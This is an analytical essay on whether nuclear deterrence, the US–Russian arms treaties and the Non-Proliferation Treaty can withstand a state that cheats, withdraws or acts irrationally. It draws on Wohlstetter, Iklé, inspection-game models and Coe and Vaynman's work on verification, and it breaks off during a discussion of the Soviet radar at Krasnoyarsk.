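# Whether nuclear arms control can survive one state that cheats or acts irrationally

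## The question, and the three arrangements it concerns

In nuclear arms control, states agree with one another to limit, reduce or forbid nuclear weapons. It coexists with an older practice, nuclear deterrence, in which states that have the weapons try to prevent attacks by threatening to strike back. Both depend on how other governments behave. A limit on missiles is less useful if one party secretly builds more, and a threat of retaliation will not stop a leader who does not care about it. Strategists have long disagreed about whether such arrangements can survive even one such participant.

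The answer may differ among three arrangements. The first is deterrence. The second is the series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their own arsenals. The third is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which nearly every other state has promised to have no nuclear weapons.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that these states had about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. In the table below, "deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces, the "stockpile" adds warheads in storage that a state could still use, and the "total" adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

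| State | First test | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | not known | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
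| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These estimates are now harder for outsiders to check, because the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 and the official declarations made under it stopped. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads during 2025.

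### Deterrence by retaliation

To deter an act is to prevent it by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie applied this idea to the atomic bomb in an essay he first drafted late in 1945. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (Miller and Arbatov, 2021) recounts his argument that no gain would be worth suffering a devastating nuclear attack, so an aggressor would hold back if its victim could retaliate in kind. Brodie concluded that the most urgent task for the United States was to guarantee that it could retaliate. If a rival does the same, each side deters the other, which strategists call mutual deterrence.

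Suppose an attacker expects to gain G and believes that the victim will retaliate with probability p and do damage C. The attacker has reason to hold back when p × C exceeds G. With nuclear weapons C is enormous, so even a modest p should be enough to deter an attack. Many writers of the 1950s therefore concluded that the balance between the superpowers would hold more or less automatically.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed that conclusion by examining p. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States only ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never reach their targets. Even if the ten were at separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he put each bomber's chance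 of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million. A few might already be in the air, but they would have to get through alert air defences. An attacker who knew this would have little to fear from the ten bombs, however destructive they were.

What deters, then, is the ability to strike second. A force that can do so must, on Wohlstetter's list, clear six hurdles:

1. operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without intolerable trouble from accidents and false alarms;
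2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. penetrate the enemy's air defences;
6. destroy targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so a force with an 80 per cent chance at each of the last five would succeed only about a third of the time. From here on, "second-strike capability" means having forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

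Without that capability, a crisis becomes dangerous even if neither side wants a war. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a motive to use them early, and a rival that sees this motive has a reason to strike first. Miller and Arbatov cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 named this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Forces that can survive an attack remove most of the motive to strike first. They also make the exact number of the other side's weapons less important, which affects how much cheating a treaty can withstand.

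Deterrence can work without a treaty or inspectors, but it requires an adversary who compares costs and gains. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, describes the core assumption as being that decision-makers can rank their preferences rationally, act on that ranking, and grow more cautious as they near the brink of war. The threat of retaliation does not prevent every war. The superpowers avoided using nuclear weapons during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, but those wars still happened. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the institute's director mentions the recent conflict between India and Pakistan as a challenge to the logic of deterrence.

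### Limits between two parties

The arsenals grew large under mutual deterrence. Each superpower wanted forces that could survive a first strike, and each also aimed at the other's forces, so every new weapon on one side gave the other another target and another threat to its own forces. Miller and Arbatov put the combined total at about seventy thousand warheads at the peak in 1986.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, were an attempt to manage this by agreement. In 1972 they produced a freeze on the number of missile launchers and a separate treaty on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which limited each country to two small defensive sites. The reason for limiting defences follows from Wohlstetter's hurdles, since a state that can shoot down most of a weakened retaliatory strike has less reason to fear striking first. The Strategic Arms Reduction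 Treaty (START I) of 1991 required substantial cuts, with elaborate verification, and New START followed in 2010.

So these treaties were largely meant to strengthen deterrence, not replace it, but they had other uses too. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on the history of such negotiations, distinguishes three purposes. Disarmament aims at fewer weapons and weaker military interests. Stability means restricting weapons that threaten the other side's retaliatory forces while allowing those that are hard to destroy, such as missile submarines. Advantage means holding a rival back more than oneself. Governments have usually pursued several of these at once. Germany and Japan, for instance, sought advantage in the naval agreements between the world wars both by working within the limits and by cheating on them. Arms control has therefore involved competition as well as cooperation,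 and cheating has been one way to compete.

A nuclear arms control treaty forms a regime, which is a set of agreed limits and the rules, monitoring and institutions that support them. In a two-party treaty, each state monitors only the other. If Moscow exceeds a limit, Washington can stop observing it too, and vice versa. The prospect of that response gives each a reason to comply. But the treaty cannot continue if either party gives it up.

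### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The parties to the NPT, in force since 1970, state in its preamble their belief that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty divides them into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China are recognised as nuclear-weapon states and agree not to transfer their weapons to anyone. Every other party agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

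Miller and Arbatov count 191 member states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty's main bargain. Nine is still fewer than officials in Washington feared in 1960, when they thought there might be as many as twenty-five nuclear-armed states within five to fifteen years.

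A state that breaks this treaty faces many other members, most of which cannot answer in kind because they have no nuclear weapons to build up again. Few would gain from starting a weapons programme because a distant state had started one, but they can withhold benefits. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* lists what non-nuclear members expect in return for forgoing nuclear weapons: easier access to nuclear energy, international policing of nuclear activity, and restraint by the nuclear-armed states. Much therefore depends on whether the large powers act together against a violator, and on whether the violator's neighbours still think it wise to forgo nuclear weapons themselves.

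### Five kinds of failure

The phrase "cheats or goes mad" covers events with little in common. Defection is any deliberate breach of an agreement, open or hidden, and secret cheating is defection that the violator hides. Iraq, for example, ran an illicit nuclear weapons programme while it was a party to the NPT. After the programme was discovered at the start of the 1990s, the IAEA drew up stronger inspection powers.

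Lawful withdrawal from a treaty is not a breach. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, in 2019 under a right that the treaty gave both parties. Article X of the NPT also allows withdrawal, with three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) notes in its account of North Korea's departure. A lawful exit can still do harm, because a state may complete most of the preparations while still a member and then attempt breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can respond.

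An irrational decision is a choice that the legitimate leader really makes, but without weighing costs and gains in the way that deterrence requires. For example, a ruler facing defeat might order a nuclear strike out of rage, knowing that the reply will destroy his own country. Chatham House compares this on a small scale to the ultimatum game, an experiment in which people turn down a low offer of money to punish the person who made it, although they lose by refusing. A related but separate case is a ruler who reasons well but has unusual preferences, and would rather risk annihilation than lose power. Either ruler may be an undeterrable actor, meaning one whose choice no available threat of retaliation would change, but neither is undeterrable by definition.

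Accident covers nuclear use that no government set out to cause, whether it results from a technical fault, a false alarm or a misreading of the other side. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US Navy ships dropped depth charges near Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons, which Chatham House counts among the close calls. Better threats do not remove this risk. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* pointed out early that a country might deter deliberate attack with high confidence and still end up at war through miscalculation.

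Unauthorised use is the use of a weapon without a valid order from the state's legitimate decision-maker. The standard worry is a rebellious commander or a contested government. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempted a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, raising concerns about who controlled the arsenal. Those concerns helped prompt Gorbachev and US President George H. W. Bush to withdraw or eliminate most kinds of short-range nuclear weapon.

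The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem does not work for the others. Inspectors may find a hidden enrichment plant, but they can do nothing about a false alarm. Electronic locks on warheads may stop a rebellious officer but not a president who has the codes.

### What it means to tolerate a failure

To say that an arrangement can "tolerate" a violator may mean that the violator gains no decisive advantage, that the other parties keep to the rules, or that no catastrophe follows.

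Suppose that two states, each with a secure second-strike capability, agree to deploy no more than 1,500 warheads, and that one of them secretly deploys fifty extra. The extra warheads do not enable it to destroy the other's submarines, so retaliation remains as certain and as destructive as before. The breach is within the margin, the amount of cheating that would leave the military balance essentially unchanged. But when the other state discovers the breach, its legislature, which had trusted the treaty, votes to leave, and the treaty ends. The violation was tolerable in the military sense, because it gave neither side a decisive advantage, but not in the political sense.

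The opposite can also happen. A single unauthorised launch could destroy a city without giving anyone an advantage, and every treaty might still be in force afterwards.

### The pessimistic argument

The case for thinking that such arrangements must eventually fail is simple, and it is best to state it in full.

Premise 1: The arrangement works only while every participant complies with the rules or responds to the threats.

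Premise 2: Over enough time, at least one participant will do neither.

Premise 3: One such failure is enough to end the arrangement or to cause a catastrophe.

Conclusion: The arrangement cannot last.

The second premise gets much of its appeal from arithmetic. If the chance of failure is q in every year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through n years without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year, that is about 61 per cent over fifty years and 37 per cent over a century, and it approaches zero over time. Adding members has the same effect as adding years. If each of 191 states had a one in a thousand chance of cheating in a given year, the chance of at least one cheating that year would be about 17 per cent.

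The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence against this than it may seem. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have faced each other with nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of use had been 1 per cent a year throughout, the chance of 77 years without nuclear use would still have been 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been 21 per cent. Chatham House allows that the world may have been lucky, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, later said of its peaceful end that "it was just luck". However, while the total risk approaches certainty if the yearly risk stays above some minimum, it can remain well short of certainty indefinitely if governments learn from close calls and the yearly risk falls quickly enough.

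The argument also works only if all three premises are true of the same kind of failure, and the examples that support one premise often do not support the next. The premise that everyone must comply or respond is plausible where a threat is the only barrier to a deliberate attack, but much less plausible for a treaty with a wide margin. The premise that somebody will eventually fail is easy to grant for secret cheating, which has already happened several times, but no leader has yet ordered a nuclear strike on a state able to reply in kind. The premise that one failure is enough holds for a warhead exploding over a city, which is a catastrophe whatever happens afterwards. A hidden laboratory is not yet a catastrophe, and whether it leads to one depends largely on how soon others find it and what they can then do.

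## When secret cheating pays, and when it does not

Around 1960, the debate on arms control concentrated on detection, and above all on how to catch a state that secretly tested a nuclear weapon. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that this left out half of the problem. A government tempted to cheat will accept some risk of detection, as Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence:

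1. world opinion turns against the violator;
2. the injured country reacts politically;
3. the injured country takes military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement;
4. the injured country takes military and political measures that go beyond restoration.

Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), which Roberts (2001) re-examined in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought that sanctions would impress a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured country would struggle to keep them up once they interfered with policies it cared about more. Restoring the old military situation has a less obvious flaw, which is that it leaves a cheater no worse off than it would have been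 without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it can gain by cheating undetected without risking a loss if it is caught.

He therefore put most weight on punishment that goes beyond restoration, mainly new military spending that would leave the violator worse off in the long run than if it had complied. But the country that inflicts this punishment must pay for the weapons and risk a faster arms race, and it signed the treaty partly to avoid both. A violator may well expect that country not to carry out the punishment.

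### The break-even rate of detection

Iklé's argument fits into a short inequality. Let p now stand for the chance that others detect the cheating in time to act on it. Let G be the violator's gain if they do not, and L its loss if they do, both compared with what it would get by complying. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL,

and solving for p gives the break-even rate of detection, G/(G + L). Above that rate, a government that weighs costs and gains will comply.

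| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | above 20% |
| 10 | 5 | above 67% |
| 10 | 0 | no rate below 100% is enough |

The bottom row is Iklé's heads-and-tails case, in which a state that has nothing to lose by cheating will try it even against very good inspectors.

Part of L comes from the treaty itself. A state that values the agreement, perhaps because it saves money or restrains a rival it fears, loses that benefit if the others withdraw. A return to the situation before the treaty therefore penalizes that state, but it leaves a cheater that never valued the treaty much no worse off.

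Detection does not guarantee a response, either. Suppose the other parties act on a violation they detect with probability r, and the violator keeps its gain whenever they fail to detect it or fail to act. To deter cheating, the product of p and r must then exceed G/(G + L). If p is 95 per cent and r is 30 per cent, the product is 28.5 per cent, which is enough when L is 40 but far too little when L is 5. Better sensors would help little here, since p is already close to its maximum. Iklé therefore wanted governments to study how a violator might discourage their reaction, evade it or absorb it.

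A discovery should count towards p only if it comes "in time", while others can still counter the violation. The response window is the time between the discovery and the point when they no longer can. Suppose inspectors have a one in five chance of noticing a secret programme in each year that it runs, independently of other years. They have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding a five-year programme before it is complete, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a one-year programme.

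No government knows p, and one that overrates its own secrecy may cheat when the true odds are against it. The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss, which a ruler in serious trouble may not do. It is still useful because it separates the three things a treaty's designers can try to change: the chance of detection, the gain from success and the loss from failure.

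### Why some cheating persists

In the inequality, p is fixed, but real inspectors decide how hard to look. Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s, when the US disarmament agency commissioned the first serious work on it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) describes a simple version with one inspector and one state. The state gets 0 if it complies, gains d if it cheats undetected and loses b if it is caught. The inspector gets 0 if the state complies, loses a if it catches a violation and loses a larger amount, c, if it misses one. When inspection is free and never produces a false alarm, the state complies as long as the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d), which is the same break-even rate as before in different notation.

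The outcome is more complicated when inspections can raise false alarms that harm both the inspector and an innocent state. If the state is certain to comply, an inspection can produce nothing except a false alarm, so the inspector does better not to inspect. But then the state does better to cheat, which makes it worthwhile to inspect, which in turn makes it worthwhile to comply. In the only equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. The inspector inspects just often enough to leave the state indifferent between complying and cheating, and the state cheats just often enough to keep inspection worthwhile.

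If α is the chance of a false alarm, e its cost to the inspector and 1 − β the chance that an inspection detects a real violation, then the state cheats with probability

q = 1 / [1 + (c − a)(1 − β) / (eα)].

Here c − a is how much smaller the inspector's loss is when it catches a violation than when it misses one. Suppose inspections catch 90 per cent of violations and raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. If the inspector's loss from a false alarm is a tenth of c − a, the state cheats about 0.6 per cent of the time. If that loss equals c − a, the state cheats about 5 per cent of the time.

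The penalty b does not appear in the formula. In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty leads the inspector to inspect less often and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. Heavy penalties seemed more effective under the break-even rule because that rule holds the inspection rate fixed.

Such percentages should not be taken literally, because a government may decide only once in a generation whether to build a bomb. Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where thousands of passengers make the same choice every day and a stable rate of cheating can be observed. The more useful result is that compliance becomes an equilibrium again if the inspector credibly announces that it will always inspect, and with what sensitivity, because the state then has no lapse in inspection to exploit. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) analyse such games in *Inspector Leadership*,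 and note that in practice inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. That record makes it tempting to cut the inspectors' budget, and a fixed schedule of inspections protects against this. But an inspectorate that never catches anyone may be working well. Krieger and colleagues, in a presentation on IAEA safeguards, call safeguards effective if compliance is the state's equilibrium strategy.

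Avenhaus also shows how much surprise inspections can lower the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose that a thorough inspection at the end of each year reveals any violation, and that the cheater's gain grows steadily until then. With no other inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain. If there is also one error-free visit during the year, and the state can see when it happens, the inspector should come at the halfway point. The cheater can then gain for at most half a year before being caught, so the penalty need exceed only half a year's gain. If the state cannot tell when the visit will come, the formulas give a necessary penalty of about 37 per cent of a year's gain.

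### How much cheating a treaty can absorb

The gain from cheating depends heavily on how many weapons the treaty allows. We can compare the same fifty hidden warheads under three different limits, the highest of which is New START's ceiling on deployed warheads.

| Agreed limit per side | Fifty hidden warheads amount to |
|---|---|
| 1,550 | about 3% of the limit |
| 200 | 25% of the limit |
| 0 | a monopoly |

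An attacker who assigns two warheads to each missile silo can use 50 extra warheads to threaten 25 more silos. A country with 400 silos and a fleet of missile submarines could easily absorb that loss, but one with 40 silos and no submarines could lose more than half of its force. If the smaller country kept its weapons at sea instead, it would have a comfortable margin even under a low limit, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

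Governments can never be completely certain that others are complying, as SIPRI observed in a study of verification, so they have to decide how much evasion would be militarily significant. According to Roberts, it became important during the Cold War to separate militarily significant Soviet cheating from breaches that cast doubt on Moscow's honesty but had little effect on American security. This approach owes a good deal to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, intended to make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. By that definition, a violation matters to the extent that it sets back those aims.

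A drawback of this standard is that states have little reason to punish a breach that does not endanger them. Roberts saw this in treaties with many members, where states in the Middle East took little interest in North Korea's violations and states in East Asia took little interest in Iraq's. If G and L shrink in proportion, the break-even rate stays the same. It is 67 per cent for a gain of 1 against a loss of 0.5, just as it is for a gain of 10 against a loss of 5. A patient violator could then commit a series of breaches that are each too minor to provoke a response but are significant together. A wide margin does not stop this, but it slows the violator, who has to build and hide far more before the balance shifts, and it gives inspectors longer to find the breaches.

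### Rearmament in a disarmed world

The margin of safety against cheating is narrowest when states have agreed to have no nuclear weapons at all. In 2007 and 2008 four former American officials, Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz, called for a world without nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed the goal in April 2009. Schelling (2009) complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that almost nobody had asked whether such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

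Schelling argued that whether a government "has" the bomb is best understood as how many it could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which he suggested does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Disarmament lengthens the time needed to produce weapons but cannot remove the ability, because the knowledge remains. Material can remain too, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower could put successful concealment in doubt.

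Next Schelling imagined a major war, or the approach of one. Every government would assume that the others were about to rearm, and would hurry to do so first. Whoever got a few weapons might use them on the enemy's nuclear facilities, or threaten to unless the enemy surrendered. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but one invented, built and used them during the war that followed. Schelling expected a "nervous world" in which a dozen or so countries would keep plans for rearmament on high alert, so that any crisis could become a nuclear one.

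An old counterargument is that the ability to rearm could itself deter breakout. New Paradigms Forum's *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear facilities around the world under international control. A government that seized the plants on its territory would have to expect others to seize theirs and build arsenals to match. Jonathan Schell later argued for this "weaponless deterrence" in his book *The Abolition*. Even Schelling allowed that the former nuclear powers might deter one another by making it known that they would promptly rearm if another did.

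How well this works depends largely on timing. Suppose a violator needs A weeks to build usable weapons, the others notice after D weeks, and they then need R weeks to build their own. The violator's monopoly lasts D + R − A weeks. If both sides need twelve weeks to build and detection takes four, the monopoly lasts four weeks, which leaves little time to exploit it. But a state that has hidden finished warheads needs no building time. It can reveal them when it likes and have a monopoly for the full twelve weeks the others need to build theirs. A hidden stock is therefore a much worse problem for weaponless deterrence than a hidden programme.

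During its monopoly, the violator might also bomb the factories in which others are trying to catch up. The capacity to rearm must therefore survive an attack, for the same reason Wohlstetter gave for bombers. Acton (2016) examined the conditions under which such deterrence would be stable and states would have little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. Critics doubt that these conditions can be met. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Could Virtual Deterrence Actually Increase the Chances of Nuclear War* raises the worry that giving up the hardware while keeping the know-how might make nuclear war more likely and bring it sooner.

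In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs can do. He argued that destroying cities has never won a war and that small numbers of nuclear weapons are poor tools for defeating armies. Japan's surrender in 1945 is the obvious counterexample, though historians still dispute how much the two bombs contributed to it. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, and that the major powers would disarm only after improving their relations and arranging a swift conventional response to any violation.

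The last of these arguments makes a disarmed world safe only by assuming that its states have already solved the problems of enforcement and rivalry. It may be right to solve those problems first. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, likewise want governments to attend more to politics than to the quality and quantity of weapons. But good relations can deteriorate after disarmament, and Schelling's race would then begin. The ability to rearm could plausibly deter open breakout among states with similar industries and well-protected plants, but it would be much less effective against a state that had secretly kept a few warheads.

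### Why states refuse the inspections that would reassure others

Better inspection can ease worries about hidden weapons, but it can also make a state easier to attack. Schelling noticed this problem when he discussed proposals to store warheads apart from their missiles. A state that lets inspectors into the stores can no longer keep their locations secret from an attacker. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

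They began by asking why states so rarely agree to arms control when they could allow inspections. Inspections can remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare. Inspectors are also cheap compared with armies, and both sides would save money if neither had to arm.

In the model, two states bargain over something in dispute. One of them, the arming state, might build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, can respond with war, limited strikes, sanctions or weapons of its own. Each round goes as follows:

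1. The monitor either takes such a costly action, which ends the game, or offers a settlement.
2. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If it has accepted, it chooses whether to invest in the weapon. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once.
4. If an attempt has failed, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state is open.

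Without an agreement, the arming state invests in weapons, and the monitor either accepts this or fights or races to prevent it. Under an agreement, the arming state refrains and the monitor rewards it with a better settlement. Both states save the costs of arming and conflict, and this saving, S, is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for good behaviour.

The transparency requirement is that detection must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Let W be what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, V what it would get if the agreement collapsed without it, and δ a discount factor slightly below 1. An agreement that relies on the monitor's own spies and satellites, a "closed deal", is possible if

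δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat: the chance of getting the weapon times its benefit, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward at stake times the chance of losing it, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the monitor detects a failed attempt. Some invented values illustrate the sizes involved. Everything in dispute is worth 100 over time (so δ is 0.99). Without an agreement, the monitor attacks at once, and the war leaves the monitor with 60, leaves the arming state with 30, and destroys the other 10. An attempt to build the weapon costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. If the weapon would raise the arming state's share in a war from 30 to 60, the monitor needs only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt in each round. If it would raise the share to 90, the monitor needs 44 per cent.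 Coe and Vaynman draw the same lesson about margin that the table of warheads above illustrates: a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

If spies and satellites cannot detect cheating at the necessary rate, the arming state can admit inspectors, an arrangement known in the model as an "open deal". But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, how many other missiles a factory makes, or who guards the ruler, and this improves the monitor's prospects in a war. If it improves them too much, the monitor would rather attack than keep its side of the bargain, and the arming state, foreseeing this, would rather expel the inspectors and arm openly. The security requirement is that inspections must not improve the monitor's prospects that much. With the invented values and the more powerful weapon, an open deal becomes impossible once inspections raise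 the monitor's share in a war from 60 to more than about 65.

The monitor therefore needs a minimum level of openness to be reassured, and the arming state can safely allow only a certain maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement exists that both sides would keep, even though both would be better off with one. The gap depends on what inspectors need to see. They can check a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium by visiting a few large plants that work slowly. They might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning such material into warheads, because that work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. The gap also tends to be wider for a secretive state, which has more to lose from foreign visitors.

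In the model, an agreement is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting the weapon and however slow the monitor's response. With good enough monitoring, the monitor learns of a breach at once and is then no worse off than if it had never signed. This result assumes that the monitor gives up no military strength by signing, which often does not hold for real treaties. A state that has scrapped missiles or closed factories under a treaty may be much worse off when a breach comes, and for such a state the length of the response window matters a great deal.

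### Iraq, the interwar conferences and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three historical cases. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden much from American intelligence before, so the United States would not trust its own sources alone. Inspections that might have settled the matter had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the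 regime. The United States took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers could be relied on to report it. In 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses in tonnage, because large ones would soon come to light. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to monitor, since an airliner factory could switch to making bombers and a conscript army could expand quickly. Inspection could have dealt with this, as the Allies' supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown, but Britain resisted it. British stocks of war material had fallen so low that ministers feared France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it if French inspectors saw them.

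Talks in 1964 on freezing strategic forces failed, but the similar SALT talks succeeded a few years later, by which time satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. Missiles on mobile launchers could evade satellites, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one production site, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American negotiators knew that the inspections could still miss some violations.

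Of the three cases, the interwar one comes closest to a test of the theory, because the governments and their rivalries were the same for ships and aircraft, and the outcomes differed as the theory predicts. The comparison between 1964 and SALT is good evidence for a similar reason, although more than satellites had changed in between. The INF case is weaker because Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off by what officials believed about it, and Soviet leaders came to see inspections as harmless in the same years that they came to want an agreement. They may have changed their minds about inspections partly because they wanted a treaty.

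Iraq provides the most direct evidence of motive, since Saddam's advisers were not addressing a foreign audience. Most of the obstruction also took place at sites tied to his personal security. But Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself about the weapons and the war would not have happened. That assumes Washington chiefly wanted disarmament. A government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to continue.

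The cases were chosen for their variety and importance, not at random. The arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over two centuries, which shows how large the races were but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The theory is also better at explaining why states sign agreements than why agreements last. The naval treaties met both requirements and still collapsed in the 1930s, after political change in Germany and Japan.

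### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

A wider survey would help with the choice of cases, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) attempts one across modern weapons technologies. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments control some weapons and not others. The paper instead compares technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. Detecting a violation takes intrusive inspection if the versions look alike, and each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the treaty if the technology is deeply integrated. Vaynman and Volpe report that the record of agreements across these technologies strongly supports their theory.

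The two properties explain where the trade-off should be mild or severe. Battleships did well on the first because they were easy to tell from liners, so spies were enough to monitor them. A uranium enrichment plant does badly on the first because much the same machines can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. But it usually stands apart from other military work, so a government can admit inspectors without showing them its air defences. Military aircraft in the 1930s had both problems. Outside observers could not confidently tell a bomber factory from an airliner factory, and inspectors inside would have learned how ready the country was for war.

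## When one side breaks a two-party treaty

No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have. Moscow violated several such treaties while they were in force, but the order of events only partly supports the idea that these violations destroyed them, because a treaty can stop working in several ways.

Breach and lawful withdrawal are only two of the ways a two-party treaty can break down. A party can also suspend it, openly ceasing to carry out some or all of its duties without leaving. Or the treaty can expire without anyone deciding to end it, because its term runs out before the parties have agreed on an extension or a replacement. Under the law of treaties, a material breach, roughly one that goes to the treaty's essentials, entitles the injured party to suspend or terminate a two-party agreement but does not oblige it to do so.

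### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted radars as well as interceptors. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland might also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. A state could make and store interceptors in secret, as Koch, Scheber and Guthe explain in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), but a large Soviet radar took five to seven years to build and satellites could see it. The rule on radars was therefore expected to give the United States several years to respond to a Soviet violation.

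In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east. One of its two buildings was 500 feet long and would eventually be 270 feet high, yet analysts had missed the radar for a year or more, perhaps because they had little reason to search that region closely.

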